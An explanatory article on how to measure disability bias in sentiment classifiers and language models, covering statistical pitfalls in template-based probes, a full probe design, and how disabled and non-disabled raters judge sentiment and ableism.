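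Two widely used measures add up each group's difference from the overall error rate without dividing by the number of groups. If every difference is 0.02, the total is 0.26 for 13 disability groups but 0.06 for three age groups. The bias would then look more than four times as large for disability as for age, although each group differs by the same amount. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend dividing by the number of groups and publishing each group's result.

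Ratios can make small changes look large. If the error rate rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, it has quadrupled, but only three more sentences in a thousand are wrong. Differences can also mislead. In Alnegheimish and colleagues' results, the templates "The ___ wanted that" and "The ___ whispered that" had almost the same ratio of "he" to "she" (1.98 and 1.96), but the differences between "he" and "she" were 0.006 and 0.087, probably because GPT-2 rarely continues the first sentence with a pronoun. Publishing the two numbers behind each comparison lets readers calculate either the ratio or the difference.

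### Signed and absolute differences

Only two of the 15 measures that can handle more than two groups show the direction of a difference. The table uses two invented tools and four disability terms to show why direction matters.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference, term 1 | -0.30 | -0.20 |
| Score difference, term 2 | -0.10 | -0.20 |
| Score difference, term 3 | +0.10 | -0.20 |
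| Score difference, term 4 | +0.30 | -0.20 |
| Signed average | 0.00 | -0.20 |
| Absolute average | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The signed average makes Tool A look perfect because its positive and negative shifts cancel. The absolute average detects the shifts but can't distinguish Tool A from Tool B, whose shifts all lower the score. A study needs both averages, and preferably the four differences as well.

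An absolute average can also be above zero without any bias, because any change of wording may move a neural model's score a little and absolute values can't cancel out. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, therefore measure how much a model's output changes when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. In 919 medical exam questions, switching the patient's gender changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time, while paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed it 14.1% of the time.

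For a fair comparison, a language model paraphrases about as much of the text as the gender switch changes. With this baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant in an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style on treatment advice. Chance alone would produce about six at a 5% threshold.

A model could still treat men and women differently even if switching gender changes its outputs as often as paraphrasing does. This would happen if most of the changes from the gender switch went in one direction and those from paraphrasing went in both. Yang and colleagues use a signed regression to look for such patterns, and found clear gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies. Their main experiments do not cover disability, but the same paraphrase baseline would suit DistilBERT or a large language model. It would be less informative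 for TextBlob, whose score can't change unless the paraphrase adds, removes or modifies a scored word.

### Sentence forms, terms, contexts and cut-offs

*Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) shows how much the mix of templates can matter. The study measured how strongly language models such as BERT associate character and personality traits with men or women. Two of its six templates were plain, as in "my father is a cautious person", and four contained the word "personality", as in "my father possesses a cautious personality".

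With the larger version of BERT, the two plain templates gave a bias score of 2.50 for traits of emotional stability, and the four with "personality" gave 0.28, which was not significant. All six together gave 1.01, close to the weighted average of those two scores. If there had been three templates of each kind, the result would have been about 1.39. BITS also has a fixed mix of sentence forms, so its averages depend on that mix in the same way.

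Results also depend on which words fill the slot. When Shrestha and colleagues cut their list of gendered words from 94 pairs to 7 common ones, the scores for all nine traits fell, including emotional stability, which went from 1.01 to 0.28. Studies of disability bias usually start with far fewer terms. In the neutral BITS templates, TextBlob's average for the five everyday terms is about -0.24 when calculated from the word values worked out earlier (the published figure is -0.23). Removing "blind" would change the average to -0.17, while removing "physically handicapped" instead would change it to -0.30.

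A similar problem arises with emotional contexts. Using only positive traits, Shrestha and colleagues found that the larger version of RoBERTa favoured women on seven of nine traits. When they added the opposite of each trait and reversed the sign of its score, the bias nearly disappeared for all but one trait. They attribute this to negative sentences being more common in ordinary text. Another possible explanation is that the model gave female words a higher probability next to any trait, good or bad, so the scores for each trait and its opposite would cancel.

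Averaging results across positive and negative templates can also hide part of an effect. In TextBlob, "blind" lowers the score of a sentence with praise but raises that of a strongly negative one, so the two changes partly cancel. A probe therefore needs enough positive, neutral and negative templates to report results for each separately. *BTC-SAM* generates its test sentences with a prompt for situations "with a sentiment or a stance", so they are less suited to testing plain mentions of a disability.

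Converting scores to labels also requires choosing a cut-off. Suppose five control sentences score 0.06, 0.10, 0.12, 0.40 and 0.60, and a disability phrase lowers each score by 0.08.

| Cut-off for "positive" | Positive before | Positive after | Sentences that lose the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.00 | 5 | 4 | 20% |
| above 0.05 | 5 | 2 | 60% |
| above 0.20 | 2 | 2 | 0% |

The score difference is -0.08 in every row. Using labels can be justified if the tool's users rely on them, but researchers should adopt the users' cut-off before seeing the results. They should also choose the control phrase in advance, because changing it in Hutchinson and colleagues' experiment changed the average effect of recommended phrases from -0.04 to +0.01.

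### Why more templates are not more evidence

A template corpus can produce thousands of sentences from a few words, and most significance tests treat each sentence as independent evidence. Venkit and Wilson analysed BITS with a linear regression of this kind. For TextBlob and the everyday terms, they report a p-value of 0.0000000000000002. Statistical software often prints this number when a p-value is too small to display, so the calculated value may be lower.

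TextBlob's average score for the everyday terms is -0.23 in all five neutral templates because each template gives the same five word values: -0.50 for "blind", about -0.38 for "deaf", -0.20 for "autistic", -0.10 for "mentally handicapped" and 0.00 for "physically handicapped".

The table shows the results of testing whether their average differs from zero. The last row includes 95 additional hypothetical templates with no scored words.

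| What counts as an observation | Observations | Average | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each term, averaged over its sentences | 5 | -0.24 | -2.6 | 0.06 |
| each sentence, 5 templates | 25 | -0.24 | -6.3 | 0.0000015 |
| each sentence, 100 templates | 500 | -0.24 | -28.9 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The p-value falls almost to zero even though the extra sentences contain no new information. The t-test assumes independent observations, but here each observation is a copy of one of five numbers.

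A researcher who wants to know whether TextBlob lowers the score for these five terms can read the answer from the list, without a significance test. A test is useful for judging whether TextBlob lowers scores for disability terms in general. The sample is then only five terms, and the p-value of 0.06 means that five terms with such different values are weak evidence about the rest.

Comparing two groups of five terms has an even stricter limit. A permutation test shuffles the group labels in every possible way and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Ten terms can form two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Even if all five disability terms scored below all five ordinary adjectives, the result could not meet Venkit and Wilson's threshold of 0.001. Seven terms in each group would make that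 possible.

Prompt variations raise the same issue for language models. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tests each question in 54 versions, combining three headers, three sets of instructions, three endings and two orders. This checks wording thoroughly, but the versions share so many parts that they are far from 54 independent tests.

### A model with random effects

Averaging each term's scores removes the false precision, but it also discards information about how the templates differ. A mixed model keeps both. For the score difference d of term i in template j, it assumes

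d = β + u_i + v_j + e_ij.

Here β is the average effect of a disability term, u_i is how far term i departs from that average, v_j is how far template j does, and e_ij is whatever remains. The model treats u and v as random draws, because the researcher wants to generalise to other terms and templates. If their standard deviations are σ_u, σ_v and σ_e, the standard error of β with I terms and J templates is

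√(σ_u² / I + σ_v² / J + σ_e² / (I × J)).

The first part shrinks only with more terms, and the second only with more templates. The next table uses assumed values of σ_u = 0.20, about the spread of TextBlob's everyday terms, and σ_v = σ_e = 0.10.

| Terms | Templates | Sentences with a disability term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.102 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.090 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 0.055 |
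| 40 | 20 | 800 | 0.039 |

Increasing the number of templates twentyfold, to 100, reduces the standard error by only about an eighth. Increasing the number of terms eightfold instead nearly halves it and requires fewer than half as many sentences.

Shrestha and colleagues used a mixed model with random effects for templates and traits. They gave more weight to sentences that were more probable under the language model, reasoning that common phrasings matter more. Their mixed model has no random effect for the individual gendered words. In a disability probe, the corresponding words are "blind", "deaf" and so on, and leaving out a random effect for them would bring back the problem with the five TextBlob values.

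The random effects in Shrestha and colleagues' model let the overall level of the scores vary between templates, but the model assumes the same gender effect in each, even though their own results show a much larger effect without the word "personality". Modelling the score difference instead, as in the formula above, lets the effect vary between templates.

### Significance and size

A small p-value shows that an average difference is unlikely to be due to chance, provided the evidence is counted correctly, but it doesn't show that the difference is large. In Czarnowska and colleagues' test of the classifier with a neutral class, the p-value for nationality was about 10⁻¹⁴, although nationality had the smallest effects of the seven attributes. For disability it was about 10⁻⁴⁴. These tests used one average per group in each template, so they show that the groups' scores differ consistently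 across templates, but not that other disability phrases would give the same result.

Shrestha and colleagues add an effect size called R², the share of the variation in scores that the group explains. They repeated an earlier test of gender bias in 104 nouns and found a similar, statistically significant score, but gender explained only 6% of the variation, which they class as small. They also applied their method to the nine categories of CrowS-Pairs and found no bias in RoBERTa in any of them, although the dataset's creators had reported some.

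R² can mislead in a sentiment probe because it depends on what else varies in the test. Suppose disability phrases lower every score by 0.20 and half the sentences contain one. If the other words produce a standard deviation of 0.10, as they might in neutral templates, R² is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.01), or 50%. If emotion words raise that standard deviation to 0.50, R² drops to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.25), or about 4%. The phrases lower scores by the same amount in both tests, but Shrestha and colleagues' scale would class the effect as large in the first and small in the second.

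For sentiment, the score difference and its 95% confidence interval are easier to interpret. For example, an estimate of -0.20 with an interval from -0.30 to -0.10 gives the direction, size and precision of the difference in the tool's own units.

### A complete probe specification

The following design applies these points to test whether a tool gives a lower score to a sentence that mentions a person's disability than to one that mentions some other characteristic.

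The researchers compile a long list of disability terms from style guides, medical sources and disabled people's own writing. They set offensive terms aside for a separate test and draw 40 of the others at random. Twenty of these, such as "deaf", "autistic" and "dyslexic", go before the noun, and the other twenty, such as "with epilepsy" and "with a visual impairment", go after it.

The probe has two kinds of controls. Descriptive controls are 40 phrases about other characteristics, such as "left-handed" and "with red hair", in the same two grammatical forms as the disability phrases. The researchers choose these before scoring anything, because selecting only controls that score zero would build in a difference between the controls and the disability phrases. Paraphrase controls keep the disability phrase and reword the rest of the sentence.

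There are 24 templates, of which 12 are neutral, 6 positive and 6 negative. These are examples of each.

| Context | With a disability term | Descriptive control |
|---|---|---|
| neutral | My deaf neighbour lives across the street. | My left-handed neighbour lives across the street. |
| neutral | My neighbour with epilepsy lives across the street. | My neighbour with red hair lives across the street. |
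| positive | My deaf neighbour cooked us a wonderful dinner. | My left-handed neighbour cooked us a wonderful dinner. |
| negative | My deaf neighbour had a dreadful holiday. | My left-handed neighbour had a dreadful holiday. |

A paraphrase control for the first sentence is "Across the street lives my deaf neighbour". The main test combines 80 phrases with 24 templates to make 1,920 sentences, as many as the 2023 version of BITS but with four times as many disability terms. Adding one paraphrase of each sentence brings the total to 3,840.

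The researchers record each sentence's raw score, and all class probabilities if the tool returns them. For a two-label model such as DistilBERT, they analyse the difference between its two raw outputs. For a large language model, they send each prompt several times, repeat the test with other prompts and count refusals separately.

The main analysis uses only the neutral templates. For phrase p in template j, the model is

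score = a_j + (β + v_j) × D + u_p + e_pj,

where D is 1 for a disability term and 0 for a descriptive control, and a_j is the template's average score with the controls. The random effect u_p now covers the control phrases too, because "left-handed" and "with red hair" may have sentiment of their own. A fixed effect for position accounts for whether the phrase comes before or after the noun. The researchers name β as the main result before they run the tool, and treat comparisons between particular conditions as exploratory.

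With the standard deviations assumed earlier, and control phrases that vary as much as the disability terms, the standard error of β is about 0.054, which gives a margin of error of about ±0.11. The probe would detect a true difference of 0.15 about four times in five, but it could not rule out a small penalty. Narrowing the margin to ±0.05 would require about 200 phrases of each kind and 40 neutral templates.

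Further analyses check whether the result depends on particular choices:

- The researchers fit the same model to the positive and negative templates separately, in case opposite shifts cancel.
- They compare the absolute change from swapping a disability term for a descriptive control with the change from paraphrasing. If the two are similar and β is near zero, the tool may only be sensitive to wording.
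- They repeat the main analysis without each term and each template in turn. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) did this with templates and found that the direction of its effects was largely stable.
- They count how many sentences change label at the cut-off that the tool's users apply.

The published results include β with its confidence interval, the average for every term, the full list of sentences and scores, the version of the tool, and the date of the test.

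## What people judge to be neutral

A probe can show that a classifier scores "My deaf neighbour lives across the street" lower than the same sentence about a left-handed neighbour. Whether the lower score is an error depends on what the right score would be, and people disagree about that. Some people think a negative score is accurate because "hearing loss" and "depression" name things most people would rather not have. Others think any drop is a mistake because someone who writes "I have a deaf friend" expresses no dislike of anything.

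Much of the disagreement comes from using "sentiment" to mean several different quantities. No study appears to have asked people to rate the sentiment of disability templates such as those in BITS. The available evidence comes from related work on word ratings, preferred phrases and judgements of ableism (prejudice against disabled people).

### The word, the writer and the facts

Mohammad (2016), in *A Practical Guide to Sentiment Annotation*, describes kinds of sentence that annotators label inconsistently. One is "neutral reporting of valenced information", such as "The war has created millions of refugees". Valence means how pleasant or unpleasant something is. The event is terrible, but nothing in the sentence shows how the writer feels. An annotator who can only choose positive, negative or neutral has to guess whether to rate the event or the writer's feelings.

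Mohammad's longer questionnaire has separate questions about the speaker's emotional state, the speaker's attitude to the main person or thing discussed, and how most people regard that person or thing. The table makes similar distinctions for three disability phrases.

| Sentence | Valence of the word or phrase | Writer's attitude to the neighbour | Fact reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| My neighbour has depression. | negative, since the word also means misery | none expressed | bad for the neighbour |
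| My neighbour is blind. | probably negative, partly because of other senses | none expressed | disputed |
| My neighbour is a wheelchair user. | probably close to neutral | none expressed | disputed |

A negative score is easiest to justify for the word "depression". *Disability Across Cultures* (Phutane and Vashistha, 2025) surveyed disabled people in the United States and India, and one Indian participant called depression "debilitating" and described how a long bout can set someone back years. Even so, a negative score for "I have depression and the staff helped me" would misrepresent the patient's opinion of the clinic.

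Supporters of the medical view and of the social model disagree about whether being blind is itself negative. The form of the sentence also affects how people judge it. "My neighbour went blind last year" reports a loss, which most readers would probably rate as negative, while "My blind neighbour lives across the street" only identifies someone. A test of how classifiers score plain mentions of disability should therefore avoid templates that describe someone becoming disabled.

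The words used to describe a disability can express an attitude toward it. "Wheelchair user" and "wheelchair-bound" may describe the same person, but *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) gives "wheelchair-bound" as an example of language that presents disability as restrictive. A lower score for "wheelchair-bound" than for "wheelchair user" could be a correct response to the writer's choice of words.

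If a score is meant to measure the writer's attitude, all three sentences in the table should score the same as their controls. If it is meant to measure how good the reported facts are, a drop for "depression" is defensible and a drop for "blind" is open to argument. In either case, "blind" should not lose points because of its use in phrases like "blind obedience".

### What annotation guidelines count as negative

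Classifiers learn from texts labelled under conflicting definitions of neutral. The guidelines in *Entity-Level Sentiment* (2024) treat purely factual statements as neutral unless the author signals a feeling, so "She has depression and hearing loss" would probably be neutral. The same sentence could well be labelled negative under the guidelines in *Sentiment Reasoning for Healthcare* (2024), which count an objective statement as negative if it lists several negative attributes.

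Other guidelines base the label on whether someone is to blame. *A Deep Learning System for Sentiment Analysis of Service Calls* (2020) counts a negative fact as negative sentiment only if another party caused it. A complaint that an agent cancelled a hearing test would get a negative label, but a mention of hearing loss would not. In *LLMs for Targeted Sentiment in News Headlines* (2024), the label depends on the writer's intention. A headline about a shortage of paediatricians is negative towards the institution if the writer meant to criticise it.

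*Emotion Ratings* (2021) instead had annotators ignore what the author felt and mark a sentence as emotional if they themselves associated an emotion with the event or situation described. Under that rule, a reader who finds deafness sad would be right to mark "I have a deaf friend" as emotional, and a deaf reader could correctly disagree.

Clearer instructions produce more agreement. In *Sentiment Analysis in the News*, Balahur, Steinberger and colleagues (2013) had annotators label 1,592 newspaper quotations. The annotators at first agreed on fewer than half. Agreement rose to 60% when the team asked only for the sentiment towards the person or thing discussed and told annotators to set aside whether the news was good or bad. It reached 81% once annotators also stopped using background knowledge and stopped interpreting what the speaker might have meant. They labelled two-thirds of the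 quotations they agreed on as neutral.

Balahur and colleagues also tried to make software separate opinion from news by having it ignore words such as "disaster" when those words defined an article's subject. The equivalent for disability would be to ignore "deaf" in a text about deafness. They report that ignoring subject words improved performance, but their results table, read as labelled, shows lower accuracy without those words in every comparison except one, where accuracy did not change. Either the labels are reversed or the method did not help.

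### Ratings of single words

Word ratings measure different things depending on the question raters are asked. In 2013, Warriner and colleagues published ratings for 13,915 English words. According to *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024), the valence ratings came from 419 people who reported how happy or unhappy they felt while reading each word. In *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective Use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons*, Mohammad (2020) recommends asking how speakers of the language perceive a word, because people agree more when asked this way.

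For disability words, the two questions could give different results. A blind rater may feel nothing on reading "blind" and still report, correctly, that most people find the word negative. The higher agreement could then come from raters all describing the same stereotype. Mohammad presents such ratings as the perceptions of most annotators, without claiming they are correct. They can include inappropriately low values for social groups, and some entries may need to be removed before use. The same caution applies to VADER's list, for which ten people rated each word.

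The ratings also don't show where neutral ends. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) treats words between -0.25 and 0.25 as neutral on a scale from -1 to 1. Mohammad, who created the lexicon used in that paper, says its midpoint doesn't necessarily separate positive words from negative ones and suggests several rough cut-offs. Converted to the same scale, they put the lower edge of neutral at -0.60, -0.34 or 0. If TextBlob's values were on that scale, "disabled" (-0.2) would be neutral with a lower edge of -0.60 or -0.34, and "blind" (-0.5) would be neutral only with a lower edge of -0.60.

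### The phrases disabled people prefer

Sharif, McCall and Bolante (2022) surveyed 519 disabled people from 23 countries about which phrases they want others to use. In *Should I Say "Disabled People" or "People with Disabilities"?*, they report that 49% preferred identity-first language ("disabled people"), 33% preferred person-first language ("people with disabilities") and 18% had no preference.

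Those percentages overstate the lead of identity-first language. They come from 895 observations, in which someone with three kinds of disability counts three times. The breakdown by country counts each person once and covers the 491 respondents from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Adding up its rows gives 208 people who preferred identity-first language (42%), 185 who preferred person-first (38%) and 98 with no preference (20%). A gap of 23 people could easily be due to chance.

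The differences between kinds of disability are larger. The table leaves out the small "other" category.

| Disability | People | Identity-first | Person-first | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 112 | 71% | 16% | 13% |
| Learning | 36 | 61% | 25% | 14% |
| Auditory | 50 | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Mental health | 122 | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| Chronic illness | 149 | 44% | 46% | 10% |
| Neurological | 53 | 42% | 47% | 11% |
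| Visual | 248 | 40% | 31% | 29% |
| Mobility | 104 | 39% | 46% | 14% |

Some respondents used both forms for themselves. One preferred identity-first language for autism and person-first for anxiety and ADHD. Preferences also varied by country. Among the British respondents, 54% chose person-first language, compared with 33% of the Americans.

Sharif and colleagues recruited through social media, word of mouth and disability organisations, and half of the 491 respondents had a visual disability, so the totals may not represent disabled people in general. Recruiting through organisations could also favour one form of language. *The relationship between disability identity and use of person-first…*, a 2021 survey of 776 people, most of them Australian, found that people with a stronger disability identity were more likely to use identity-first language.

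Preferences also differ over particular words. Levy and colleagues (2021) surveyed 63 disabled people and found that some considered a term respectful while others gave the same term as an example of disrespect. Sharif and colleagues report that Levy's respondents overall found "disabled people" the most respectful term, but the US style guides behind Hutchinson and colleagues' lists advise against "a disabled person". In *Autism related language preferences of English speaking individuals across the globe*, Keating and colleagues (2022) surveyed 654 autistic people. They recommend asking individuals what they prefer and, when in doubt, using terms such as "autistic person".

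Someone who prefers "person with epilepsy" may consider "epileptic person" badly worded and still see no negative feeling in a sentence that contains it, so these preferences are not sentiment ratings. But they do affect whose writing gets a lower score, because TextBlob lowers the score for "disabled" but not for "disability". In the survey, 61% of people aged 18 to 25 preferred identity-first language, compared with 31% of those aged 61 to 70. If people write as they prefer, TextBlob will tend to score younger disabled people's sentences lower than older disabled people's, even when the sentences report the same things.

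### Ratings of ableism and harm

Three recent studies asked disabled people to judge language for ableism or harm, which can differ sharply from sentiment. "It's amazing how positive you are!" is mostly praise, yet American participants in Phutane and Vashistha's study gave it 5.28 out of 10 for ableism. "The doctor confirmed my hearing loss" may be bad news, but it isn't prejudiced. Ableism ratings therefore can't supply the right sentiment score for a template, though they show how much the choice of raters can matter.

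Phutane and Vashistha recruited 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India to rate social media comments from 0 to 10 for toxicity and ableism. Of the 100 English comments, 85 were ableist according to the earlier dataset that supplied them. The table gives the average ableism ratings for those 85 and for three individual comments.

| Comment | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 85 ableist comments | 6.47 | 6.97 |
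| "It's amazing how positive you are!" | 5.28 | 1.63 |
| A comment calling someone with ADHD a superhero | 6.89 | 2.40 |
| "Are you sure your partner loves you?" | 0.67 | 8.13 |

The averages differ by only half a point because large differences in opposite directions mostly cancel. American participants found the praise condescending, while Indian participants tended to see it as a sincere attempt to encourage. Americans found the remark about a partner rude to anyone, disabled or not, but Indian participants thought it could make a disabled person fear being a burden. The researchers aimed for only three to five ratings per comment, so the figures for single comments are rough.

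The 15 comments that were not ableist also scored above zero, with averages of 1.12 in the United States and 2.43 in India. Raters evidently use the bottom of a scale differently. A study of neutral sentences would have the same problem at the middle of the scale, so it needs ratings of the control sentences too.

Smith and colleagues looked for subtler ableism in seven short stories that GPT-4o had written about disabled characters. They recruited 110 disabled people, each of whom read a story about someone with a disability like their own and rated every sentence. Their agreement was low to moderate. Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, ranged from 0.18 for reduced mobility to 0.40 for intellectual and learning disabilities. All the participants had a degree and some training on disability or diversity, so people without that background might have judged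 the stories differently.

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) tested three language models with 175 prompts about disability. Four annotators with experience of disability labelled the 525 answers harmful or safe, with two annotators for each answer. The two agreed on 73% of the answers, with an average kappa of 0.31. They agreed fairly well about physical danger and stereotypes, but for pity the kappa was only 0.09, barely better than chance. The annotators also rated the prompts, and each gave the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability.

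"Disabled raters" is too broad a group for a probe, because a deaf rater may know no more than a hearing one about how "wheelchair user" sounds to people who use wheelchairs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their team had no direct experience of being deaf or hard of hearing.

None of the three studies had a non-disabled group rate the same material as disabled raters, so the size of the gap between them is unknown. The closest comparison is in *DisaBench*, where a fifth rater settled the 143 answers on which the annotators had split. This rater had experience of testing AI systems but not of living with a disability, and called 57 of the answers harmful (40%). The annotators had given each answer one harmful and one safe rating, a rate of 50%. Kim and colleagues report that the fifth rater flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the category. One person's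 decisions can't show whether this came from a lack of experience with disability or from a higher threshold for calling an answer harmful.

Language models are a poor replacement for either group. In Phutane and Vashistha's study, four American models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the ableist comments 8.56 for ableism on average, well above the ratings from disabled participants in both countries. Four Indian models averaged 6.10. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to compare their ratings with people's first.

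### Languages other than English

Translating an English probe word for word can change what it tests. Kim and colleagues point out that "handicapped" is offensive in English, while its French equivalent is standard in government use. Mohammad notes that automatic translations of two English lexicons cover more than 100 languages. A French lexicon made this way could carry over a low value that English speakers gave to "handicapped", and a French probe would then measure English speakers' attitude to the word.

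*NepEMO* (2025) shows that "depression" is ambiguous in Nepali as well as in English. Its annotators labelled Reddit posts in Nepali for emotions that included depression, fear and sadness. Under the guidelines, a post that expressed depression was negative and a request for guidance was neutral. Annotators could therefore choose either label for a post that mentions a diagnosis of depression and asks which clinic to call.

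Phutane and Vashistha translated their 100 comments into formal and casual Hindi. Indian participants rated the Hindi and English versions about equally, but the comparison is weak because the English raters came from an online panel and the Hindi raters mostly from disability organisations and personal contacts. The American models' ratings differed far more between the two languages. Their average toxicity rating for "What is wrong with you?" was 8.32 in English and 3.17 in Hindi. A tool's results for English disability phrases may therefore be a poor guide to how it treats their translations.

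Formality affected how participants judged some comments. They found "Why don't you get better glasses?" rude in formal Hindi but took it as a friend's question in casual Hindi. The researchers report a significant overall effect of formality on toxicity ratings, though their test statistic of -1.86 corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. A Hindi probe that addresses the reader should still include both forms, since a template in only one may suggest a relationship between speaker and reader that the English original leaves open.

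### How to run a validation study

A validation study would collect the missing human ratings. Disabled people should help choose the phrases and templates before anyone rates them. *DisaBench* offers a model for this. More than 100 disabled people took part in workshops on how AI systems fail them. In later working sessions, disabled contributors could veto any category of harm they did not consider meaningful. In a sentiment study, disabled contributors could reject phrases that nobody uses, such as "visually enabled friend", and point out templates that suggest pity.

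Raters would answer three questions about each sentence, on a scale from -3 to +3 with an extra option for "can't tell":

- How does the writer feel about the person described?
- Is what the sentence reports good or bad for that person?
- Is the language positive or negative overall?

The last question follows Mohammad's simpler questionnaire, which *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) used to label tweets. This question is also the closest to what most sentiment tools are supposed to measure. The other two questions show whether a low overall rating comes from the perceived attitude or from the facts.

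Each rater should see only one version of each template. Someone who reads about a deaf neighbour and then a left-handed neighbour in otherwise identical sentences may guess the purpose and give equal ratings on principle. Unrelated sentences would help hide the pattern, and some should contain obvious praise or complaints to catch careless raters. VADER's makers paid raters bonuses for matching the group average, but the researchers should not do so here.

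Combining 20 phrases, half of them controls, with 12 neutral templates gives 240 sentences. Ten ratings per sentence from each group would require 200 disabled and 200 non-disabled raters, each rating 12 test sentences. The study would also need extra raters with each disability named in the phrases. It should record their country, age and first language, and recruit some of them outside disability organisations.

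The next table shows invented results for two phrases, converted to a scale from -1 to +1. Each number is the average rating with the disability phrase minus the average with the controls.

| Phrase and question | Disabled raters | Non-disabled raters |
|---|---|---|
| blind: writer's attitude | 0.00 | -0.05 |
| blind: facts reported | -0.10 | -0.45 |
| depression: writer's attitude | 0.00 | -0.05 |
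| depression: facts reported | -0.50 | -0.55 |

If these were real, TextBlob's -0.50 for "blind" would be far too low as a measure of attitude, whichever group set the standard. As a measure of facts, it would match the non-disabled raters and contradict the disabled ones. VADER's average difference of -0.47 for "depression" would be about right on the facts according to both groups and wrong about the attitude. (To calibrate the human scale against the tool's, the raters should also score sentences with mildly negative words such as "boring".)

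Pooling ratings from disabled and non-disabled people would hide their disagreement about "blind". About 16% of people worldwide have a significant disability, according to Kim and colleagues' source. If the same share of raters were disabled, the average rating for the factual sentences would be -0.39, close to the non-disabled raters' average. A majority vote could remove the disabled raters' view altogether.

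Smith and colleagues protected minority views by keeping any phrase that at least two participants flagged for a similar reason. This rule is useful for collecting possible problems but too lenient as a standard for sentiment. With 16 raters, a phrase that only one person in ten would flag has about an even chance of getting at least two flags. Publishing the full spread of ratings for each sentence and group would preserve minority views and show how common they are.

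Individual ratings would be better still, but they can identify people when a group is small. Kim and colleagues plan to publish their prompts and the models' answers but will withhold the labels to protect their annotators' privacy. A larger study could ask raters for permission before collecting anything, then release each person's ratings with only broad details, such as a general type of disability and an age range.
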